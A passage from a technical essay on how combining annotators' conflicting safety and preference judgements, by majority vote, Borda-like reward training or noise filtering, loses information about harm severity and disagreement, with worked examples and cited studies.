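| Majority | Kept | Kept | Kept | Unsafe |

A developer who takes a vote on each rule finds, by two to one each time, that the response breaks none of them, and labels it safe. A vote on the overall verdict would be three to none for unsafe. The order of combination also changed the label in the bleach example, but there the annotators were divided on the final answer.

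*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the reverse of this case. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts each condition, but every employee rejects one, so all three vote against the purchase.

List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They consider methods that meet three conditions:

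- The method works for any combination of individual judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- It gives everyone equal weight.
- It settles every question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question.

No such method can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete and consistent, and will include everything that follows from them. The proof applies whenever two or more people judge at least two separate claims and their combination, so it covers almost any annotation scheme with several rules.

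A developer has to give up one of the conditions. One option is to have annotators vote only on the individual rules and deduce the verdict from the results, which would label the response in the table safe. Another is to give one person authority over the outcome. A third is to bring annotators' views closer together, perhaps through discussion. List and Pettit cite a theorem that majority voting is always consistent if an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end.

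Annotators who differ only in strictness satisfy that condition, because the stricter ones flag everything the lenient ones flag and more. The three annotators in the table do not satisfy it, because each flags something the other two accept. The paradox is therefore a risk when annotators look for different kinds of harm, but not when they differ only in strictness.

The response in the table is unsafe if each annotator noticed a real violation that the others overlooked, and safe if each misread one rule. If the annotators had given only an overall verdict, all three would have answered "unsafe" and their disagreement about the rules would not be visible. Some designs, such as Sparrow's rating experiment, do not allow a choice between the two verdicts because no annotator judges every rule.

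### Majority preferences that go in a circle

Majority preferences between pairs of responses can also form a cycle, which leaves no overall winner. Suppose a user asks about a dangerous chemical reaction, and three annotators rank a refusal, a vague answer and a full explanation. The first wants to give out as little information as possible, so ranks the refusal first and the full explanation last. The second ranks the vague answer first, as a compromise, and the refusal last. The third ranks the full explanation first and the vague answer last, because a vague answer could cause an accident. Two of the three therefore prefer the refusal to the vague answer, two prefer the vague answer to the full explanation, and two prefer the full explanation to the refusal.

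| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Refusal | Vague answer | Full explanation |
| Annotator 2 | Vague answer | Full explanation | Refusal |
| Annotator 3 | Full explanation | Refusal | Vague answer |

The annotators prefer the refusal to the vague answer, the vague answer to the full explanation, and the full explanation to the refusal, each by two to one. Each person's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. A reward model can't assign scores that match all three preferences, because the refusal would have to score higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) includes a proof that scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle.

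*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealised setting, training a reward model on majority-vote labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Here each of the three responses wins one contest, so their scores tie. The tie makes people look indifferent when they in fact disagree firmly.

Well-established voting methods that break cycles can disagree about the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. C wins if voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second. A wins if the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated and its votes transfer to the others. B wins if the narrowest majority, the one for A over B, is ignored.

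Another approach is to choose among the responses at random. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the responses so that no other mixture would beat the chosen one in a majority vote on average. For the chemistry question, each response would get a probability of one third. That seems fair to the annotators, but it would be an odd safety policy, because a malicious user could keep asking until they got the full explanation.

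Cycles are probably too rare to be the main worry. They require at least three responses to the same prompt, and even if three annotators ranked three responses at random, a cycle would appear in only one in 18 cases on average. Annotators who share some standards should produce fewer.

### What a majority vote removes from hate speech labels

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), every annotator chose either "hateful" or "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad but not on how bad.

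The other 545 posts matter more for a safe-or-unsafe label than those on this border, which the researchers emphasise. At least one annotator thought each of the 545 was normal while another thought it was offensive or hateful, so a majority vote determines whether the dataset records any harm in the post.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers to test whether treating the labels differently would help. Accuracy in the table is measured against the majority label, and the last column shows mistakes on the 405 border posts.

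| Training | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| A separate output for each annotator, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

They conclude that none of these methods recovers what the majority vote removed, and that developers should instead change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The confidence figures suggest that majority labels make a classifier overconfident on contested posts. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because disagreement limits how well any classifier can predict three people's majority label, just as it limits a reward model's accuracy. The accuracy test also doesn't measure whether a classifier has correctly learned how people's judgements split.

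The researchers acknowledge that having only three annotators per post is also the study's main limitation. A 2–1 vote could mean that one person had a different threshold for hatred or misread the post. To look for misreadings, they compared the words that annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs who chose different labels on border posts, 58.2% had highlighted mostly the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones, so these annotators had evidently noticed the same things. But matching highlights don't rule out a misreading, because someone who misunderstood a sentence may still highlight a slur in it as the obvious word.

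### When several responses are acceptable

Asking annotators to choose between responses can lose information even when they hardly disagree. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of responses, and accepted more than one in 70% of cases.

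For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of raters. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, all three raters accepted a response with practical advice, and two accepted another that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the second one.

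In Chua and colleagues' study, 79% of prompts had two or more responses that a majority of raters accepted. Raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, the figure would still have been about 80%. The 79% therefore shows that raters were easy to satisfy, but it isn't evidence that they agreed on which responses were good, or that aggregation conceals a consensus, as Chua and colleagues suggest.

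The choice of a single winner was also often arbitrary, because two or more responses tied for first place on 44 prompts (41%). The first response in each set won on 57 prompts and the third on only 14, although a majority found the third acceptable on 73. Chua and colleagues treat this gap as a distortion caused by choosing one winner, but the way they broke ties may explain much of it.

The study did not measure harm or train a reward model, and it involved few people. Its more persuasive lesson is that forcing annotators to choose between two acceptable responses hides the fact that both were acceptable. The separate safety labels in *Safe RLHF* would record that.

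### Social choice theory or one written policy

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions, when they choose annotators, questions and rules for combining answers. Developers already combine conflicting judgements, even if they don't think of it that way, and social choice researchers have spent decades studying the flaws of each method. Conitzer and colleagues expect deliberately chosen methods to be fairer, to produce more accurate answers to factual questions and to win wider public acceptance. They propose, among other things, that several people rank the responses to each prompt and that developers combine the rankings by a stated voting rule before training.

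The most serious objection to settling disagreements by vote is that a voting rule cannot make itself legitimate. Social choice theory shows that every voting method has a flaw, and someone outside the vote still has to decide which flaw to accept, who may vote and which responses they vote on. Careful counting does not give a few dozen contractors the authority of an electorate. A fair count can also give the wrong answer about harm, because most people cannot tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a majority may be comfortable with language that threatens a minority.

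Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to give experienced evaluators more weight, and that groups with very different values might be better served by separate AI systems. Separate systems could help with matters of taste or offence, but they would not protect people from a neighbour who picks the system with the most permissive rules on violence.

Alternatively, the developer can write one policy and train annotators to apply it. Users can read a published policy and know who is responsible for it, and the same request should get the same treatment whoever labels it. A policy also supplies the single right answer that majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method assume. In List and Pettit's terms, the developer avoids inconsistency by taking authority over the outcome.

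Critics can answer that a written policy does not remove the need to combine people's judgements. Halpern and colleagues point out that written principles are themselves a product of combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. A developer's policy team makes these choices in private, and its members may be far more alike than the system's users are. Close agreement among trained annotators then makes the result look more objective than it is. A detailed standard does not guarantee agreement either, since the three psychiatrists disagreed despite sharing a rubric.

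The two approaches can be combined. Conitzer and colleagues note that the public could choose the principles by a collective procedure, and trained people or software could then apply them. That would suit harms on which views differ, such as insults, better than harms that depend on technical knowledge, where a vote on general principles would be little help in judging a particular recipe. Whichever approach a developer takes, storing every annotator's answer makes it possible to change the method later. Anyone with the five original ratings can calculate the mean, the median or a jury's verdict, but the label "safe" alone doesn't show that two people saw grave harm.

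## What the reward model cannot recover from the labels

Few preference datasets hold five ratings of every response. Most contain each pair of responses only once, with a label recording which one an annotator preferred, as Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. A developer with such a dataset cannot recalculate the labels using another rule, and the reward model can learn about harm only from which response in each pair was preferred.

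### Different judgements with the same label

Each row of the table compares two cases in which an annotator prefers one response to another for very different reasons or to very different degrees, but the labels have the same form.

| What the label omits | One judgement | Another judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The rejected response contains a spelling mistake | The rejected response contains dangerous medical advice |
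| Acceptability | The preferred response is a sensible warning | The preferred response is an outline for hurting a neighbour, and the rejected one is a full plan |
| Ties | The preferred response is clearly better | The annotator sees no difference but has to choose |
| Reasons | The bleach warning loses because the annotator thinks it is dangerous | The bleach warning loses because it names the wrong chemicals |

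The loss of severity would matter even if one person supplied every label and never made a mistake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove this with two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the safer answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better-spelled answer to a cooking question. One developer cares more about the medical answer, and another about the spelling. Both prefer the same answer to each prompt, so they produce identical labels. Any training method that uses only these labels must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the model they consider worse.

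More labels would not help the reward model much in distinguishing serious harms from minor errors. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to a mistake and good medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both preferences about the same strength.

In safety data, both responses in a pair are often unsafe. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models on more than a million comparisons. For safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs and both were safe in 47%. The remaining 18% had one safe response and one unsafe response.

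Some annotation schemes exclude ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators six options, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, because they wanted people to look closely at small differences. Annotators could mark both responses as invalid, but the researchers excluded those answers. For each pair, they then averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. They dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at zero, and another 10% in which even the three most similar answers were far apart.

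These steps raised weighted Cohen's kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. Agreement rose because the researchers removed the answers on which the annotators disagreed, not because the annotators became more reliable.

Wang and colleagues kept the annotators' written reasons and tested whether a reward model could learn from them. On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model picks the better of two responses, a model trained to write a reason before naming the winner scored 88.1 out of 100. The same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the winner. Imitating the reasons did not help, but a developer could still use them in other ways, such as to find annotators who misread the task.

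### How the training loss counts votes

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the frank warning about cleaning products to a refusal, and value the difference at +1. The other 40% think the warning is gravely harmful and value the difference at −10. The average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4,

so on average people would be better off with the refusal.

Now suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs like this one, each judged by one person. About 600 labels favour the warning and 400 favour the refusal. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of labels, 60%, which gives a gap of

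ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

in favour of the warning. The training loss has in effect counted votes, so a judgement of −10 had no more effect than a judgement of −1 would have had.

A very different population could produce the same labels. Suppose everyone mildly prefers the warning, by 0.41, but answers with the random error that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. About 60% of labels again favour the warning and the fitted gap is again 0.41, which is now the correct average. The average in the earlier population was −3.4, but the labels do not show which population produced them.

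If a model starts out giving the warning and the refusal equally often, reinforcement learning with a penalty strength β of 0.1 would make it give the warning about 58 times as often as the refusal.

### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that a reward model trained in this way on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to the other responses to the same prompt. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of responses, and a model that can give any response any score.

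The Borda count is equivalent to an election in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. With two responses, this is a majority vote. The next table adds a vague warning, which tells the user not to mix cleaning products but doesn't name any. Each person's values are relative to the refusal.

| | Refusal | Vague warning | Frank warning |
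|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value to 40% of people | 0 | −0.5 | −10 |
| Average value | 0 | 0.34 | −3.4 |
| Borda count | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The frank warning has the highest Borda count and the lowest average value. The 40% who object to it affect its count only by ranking it last, so the count would be the same if they valued it at −0.6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on that distribution. Ordinary carelessness might fit these assumptions, but they fail when a response matters far more to a minority than to everyone else. In their example, a chatbot advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of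 aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Poorer students then lose information they need to afford college, in exchange for a small convenience to the majority.

The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, training ranks the second response first. At 4%, training ranks the first response first, even though the groups' values are unchanged. The proofs cover direct preference optimisation, but the same reasoning applies to training with a separate reward model.

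This does not show that the average is always the better rule. Shirali and colleagues favour it because other weighted combinations count some people more than others. But averaging gives more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It also relies on honest and comparable numbers. In the cleaning example, the 40% may well have exaggerated when they valued the warning at −10, since health departments publish the same warning. If they really valued it at −1, the average would be +0.2 and the warning would be the right choice. A developer who records only the winner of each comparison gets the Borda count by default, but a developer could also reasonably choose it because extreme values affect it less.

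### Helpfulness and harmlessness labels in one model

Hidden context can come from the annotation scheme as well as from the annotators. A reward model trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons receives no input indicating which question the annotator answered.

To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues paired safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and checked which response each reward model scored higher. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, but it did no better than guessing when picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs. The model trained on both preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs and picked the more helpful response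 to ordinary prompts 68.2% of the time.

The harmful responses were usually more helpful in the narrow sense that they did what the user asked. When the two sets of labels were combined, a large advantage in helpfulness could therefore outweigh harm. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores, so the figures do not show how often a chatbot trained on those scores would comply with a jailbreak.

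### Whether reward models detect disagreement

A reward model can give two responses nearly equal scores because annotators were indifferent between them or because they firmly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score gap can at least distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs on which they agree. They treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement and measured AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

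The study's own single-score reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets, and two large public models scored 0.40 and 0.49 on the one dataset where the researchers could test them. These scores are below 0.5, so the reward gaps tended to be slightly larger on the contested pairs. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not help. It made the model less decisive everywhere. In one dataset, the average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs where they agreed on a tie.

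Most of these disagreements involved length, style or unclear prompts, so the results might differ for judgements of harm. But in one of the two datasets, a fifth of the disagreements the researchers classified involved two different ways of refusing.

Lin and colleagues tested how consistently one model answers, while Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of different people, so their results may both hold even though they seem to conflict. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare 512 pairs from Anthropic's data 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest reward gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on more than half. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it did so on fewer than 40%. A reward model may give small gaps to pairs that are hard to judge but not to pairs that divide people with firm views.

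Huo and colleagues tested whether reward models' internal representations of a response contain information about harm and five other qualities. They kept each model fixed and trained a small classifier on its representations. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for three of the 16 models in their main comparison.

| Reward model | Harmful or harmless | Harmful, mildly harmful or harmless | Helpful or unhelpful |
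|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 87.3% | 71.1% |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5% | 48.0% | 74.5% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 45.5% | 71.7% |

UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B had the two highest scores for helpfulness on the easier test and the two lowest for harmlessness. Both scored 54.5% for harmlessness, which suggests that the classifier found so little information about harm that it gave every response the more common label. No model ranked near the top for all six qualities.

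The high test scores do not show that a reward model recovered degrees of harm from comparisons, or that its final score reflects them. The classifier learned from about 12,000 separate harm labels, and the language model underneath a reward model may have represented harm before preference training.

### Using the strength of a preference

Anthropic gave equal weight to every comparison it kept, but a developer who has asked annotators how strongly they prefer a response can include the answer in the loss. Meta's annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure". Meta then subtracted a margin from the score gap:

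loss = −ln sigmoid(gap − margin).

The loss stays high until the preferred response outscores the other by more than the margin. In the stronger of two versions, the margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the clearest preferences to the closest. On Meta's helpfulness test, this version raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but lowered it slightly on the closest pairs. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, which *Llama 2* notes could disturb reinforcement learning.

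These margins would barely change the result in the cleaning example. Suppose the 600 people who prefer the warning call it "slightly better" and the 400 who object call the refusal "significantly better". With margins of 1 and 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.40, almost the same as before and still in favour of the warning. Even a larger margin for the objections would not reverse the preference. Each label's gradient is at most 1 whatever its margin, so the 400 objections contribute at most 400, while the other 600 labels contribute about 439 in the opposite direction when the gap is zero.

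Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

loss = −strength × ln sigmoid(gap).

The 400 objections now count as 1,200 and the other labels as 600. The fitted gap is ln(600 / 1,200), or −0.69, in favour of the refusal. The limit of 3 still loses some of the severity. If only 20% of people objected, their labels would count as 600 against 800 for the rest, so the warning would win even though the average would be −1.2.

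On RewardBench, the multiplied loss scored 92.7 overall, and the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5. On the safety section, the margin loss scored highest at 94.6, followed by the multiplied loss at 93.2 and the ordinary loss at 90.5. RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, so it cannot show whether a model has learned how much worse one response is than another.

Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar answers, which would also have removed the objections before training. If three of five annotators called the warning slightly better and two called it much worse, only the three mild answers would remain. The dataset would record a slight preference for the warning, with no sign that anyone disagreed.

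Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength more finely by asking five annotators how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one response with another. They gathered more than 25,000 such judgements, and annotators reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. The training loss is the squared difference between the score gap and the stated amount, so with enough data the gap approaches the average stated amount, which would be −3.4 in the cleaning example.

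To test the method, the researchers had annotators choose between two simple models that differed on three prompts. Training on the stated amounts selected the annotator's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on winners alone. In a full training run, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of pairs, and the model trained on winners did so in 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each pair by the amount annotators would pay, the figures rose to 56.7% and 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, which would be expected if it prioritised more serious differences.

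The method is promising for severity, but money may be a poor measure of harm to other people. An annotator may offer more for a better answer to their own question than to protect a stranger from an attack. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a similar scale. This would prevent a generous annotator from dominating, but would also reduce the influence of someone who sees grave harm in many responses.

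### Estimating disagreement with an AI model

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to add information about disagreement without hiring more annotators. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times. They then set the pair's margin according to how evenly the model's answers split. A 10–0 split gives a margin of 1, a 6–4 split gives 0.2 and a 5–5 split gives 0.

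Three people then estimated, for 150 pairs, how many of ten users would prefer each response. On pairs from datasets that the reward model had not trained on, the correlation between its predictions and these estimates rose from 0.38 to 0.49. On pairs from its training datasets, it rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. On Anthropic's data it stayed at 0.97, which left almost no room for improvement. Each dataset contributed only 25 pairs, so the results for individual datasets are rough.

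The margin reflects how many judgements fall on each side but not how strong they are. A 6–4 split on the cleaning pair would give a margin of 0.2 whether the minority objected mildly or strongly. Ten answers from one language model may also split differently from ten people's answers, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed.

### Predicting a range of scores

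Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and another predicts the probability of each of several fixed scores. Both need only ordinary preference labels and learn the spread from inconsistencies between comparisons.

The models' predicted scores did show that Anthropic's data mixed two questions. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variance in scores when the data covered only helpfulness and 77% when they covered only harmlessness, but only 53% when they covered both. The researchers also ranked responses by the low end (first percentile) of their predicted score range. In the fixed-score version, this reduced the share of jailbreak pairs in which the model preferred the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, without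 reducing its accuracy on helpfulness.

Judging a response by its worst plausible score is cautious. It would favour the refusal in the cleaning example, but it could let a small minority block a useful warning.

The predicted spread does not show which side feels more strongly. For one pair, the mean-and-deviation version predicts that A wins with probability

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

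where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A 60% win rate requires the fraction in brackets to be about 0.25. A mean gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits the labels exactly as well as a gap of 2.5 with a deviation of 10. In both cases the warning has the higher mean, although its true average is 3.4 points lower than the refusal's.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this by using more information from annotators. Their mean-and-deviation model learned from several people's answers to each pair, including ties and whether a preference was slight or significant. It detected contested pairs with an AUC of 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, and predicted winners as accurately as an ordinary reward model. The earlier method, trained only on the winners of the same pairs, reached 0.55 and 0.57 and predicted winners much less accurately. A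 third model, which learned the distribution of annotators' ratings from 1 to 5, reached 0.65. Even this model, given one contested pair and one agreed pair, would identify the contested one only about 65% of the time.

### Separate scores for criteria and groups

If the developer knows which question each annotator answered, they can train a separate model on the answers to each question, as in *Safe RLHF*. Meta also trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety model scored an explanation of how criminals set up a Ponzi scheme at 0.21 out of 1, while the helpfulness model scored it at 0.98.

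Meta also added the annotators' safe-or-unsafe labels to the safety model's loss, much as such labels are used to fix a cost model's zero point. With a fixed threshold, the share of unsafe responses that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Average accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so the labels mainly helped the model recognise unsafe responses. Meta does not report how many safe responses the model wrongly flagged, so some of the gain could have come from flagging more responses overall.

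To score groups of people separately, a developer must know who gave each label. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the average value across groups from anonymous labels. Pairing each label with another from the same annotator allows a partial correction. Such pairs could help distinguish the two populations in the cleaning example. Two answers from one person to the same question would always match if people hold firm views, but would match only 52% of the time if they answer at random around a mild preference.

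Knowing which group each label came from still does not reveal severity. In the cleaning example, the 60% would always choose the warning and the 40% would always choose the refusal. A separate model for each group would therefore be trained on unanimous labels, and its loss would keep falling as the gap between its scores for the two responses grew. The labels would show which response each group preferred, but not that one group valued the difference at 1 and the other at 10.

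### Treating disagreement as noise

Other methods try to remove unreliable labels. Lin and colleagues train an initial reward model and keep the pairs with the largest gaps between its scores. They report that models trained on the filtered data performed better, even with fewer examples. This filter needs no extra annotation, but it would tend to remove pairs like the cleaning one, whose gap is only 0.41. The final model would then have to score borderline harms based on what it learned from clearer cases.

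*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method that compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts. It scores each possible match by adding the distance between the texts to the difference between label and prediction. It then matches only a set fraction of the data, keeping the total score as low as possible, and leaves the rest out of training. Pan and colleagues report that it outperforms existing methods for noisy labels.

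This is a sensible way to handle annotators who click at random, but SelectiveRM, like Dawid and Skene's method, assumes that every response has one true score. If the developer set the fraction at 60% in the cleaning example, the method could discard all the objections and learn that everyone prefers the warning.

The same assumption affects Pan and colleagues' estimates of noise in well-known datasets. Software that looks for mislabelled examples flagged 39.0% of Anthropic's data but only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. Anthropic's annotators may have been less careful, but part of the 39% may also come from treating comparisons as absolute judgements. The analysis counts 321,600 examples in Anthropic's data, about twice the number of pairs, which suggests that each response was entered separately as "good" or "bad". A harmful response that beat a worse one would then count as good, while a similar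 response that lost to a refusal would count as bad. These labels would contradict each other even if both annotators had chosen correctly.

### Losses that no training method can undo

When two sets of judgements produce the same labels, a training method that uses only those labels must give the same result for both. The judgements may differ in severity, acceptability or reasons, but changing the loss cannot recover those differences.

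Reward models may represent some harms as graver than others without any help from annotators, because their underlying language models have already learned from a great deal of text about poisons, crimes and spelling mistakes. The results of Huo and colleagues are consistent with this, and it probably makes reward models better than the labels alone would allow. But these differences in severity come from that text rather than from the people whose judgements the model is supposed to learn, and a developer whose labels record only which response was preferred cannot check whether they match those judgements.

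Information that a developer collected but left out of the combined labels is easier to restore than information it never collected. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets that had been available only with combined labels. The individual answers still existed, so the researchers could release them and train new models on them.

Collecting more labels of the same kind would recover only the split between annotators, and even that would take many labels. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a 60/40 split to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 93 labels for a single pair. Even an exact 60/40 split would fit both populations in the cleaning example. The populations could be told apart with far fewer annotators if each also rated how harmful the warning was. With ten annotators, there would be a 99.4% chance of at least one reporting grave harm in the divided population,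 and no chance in the other.
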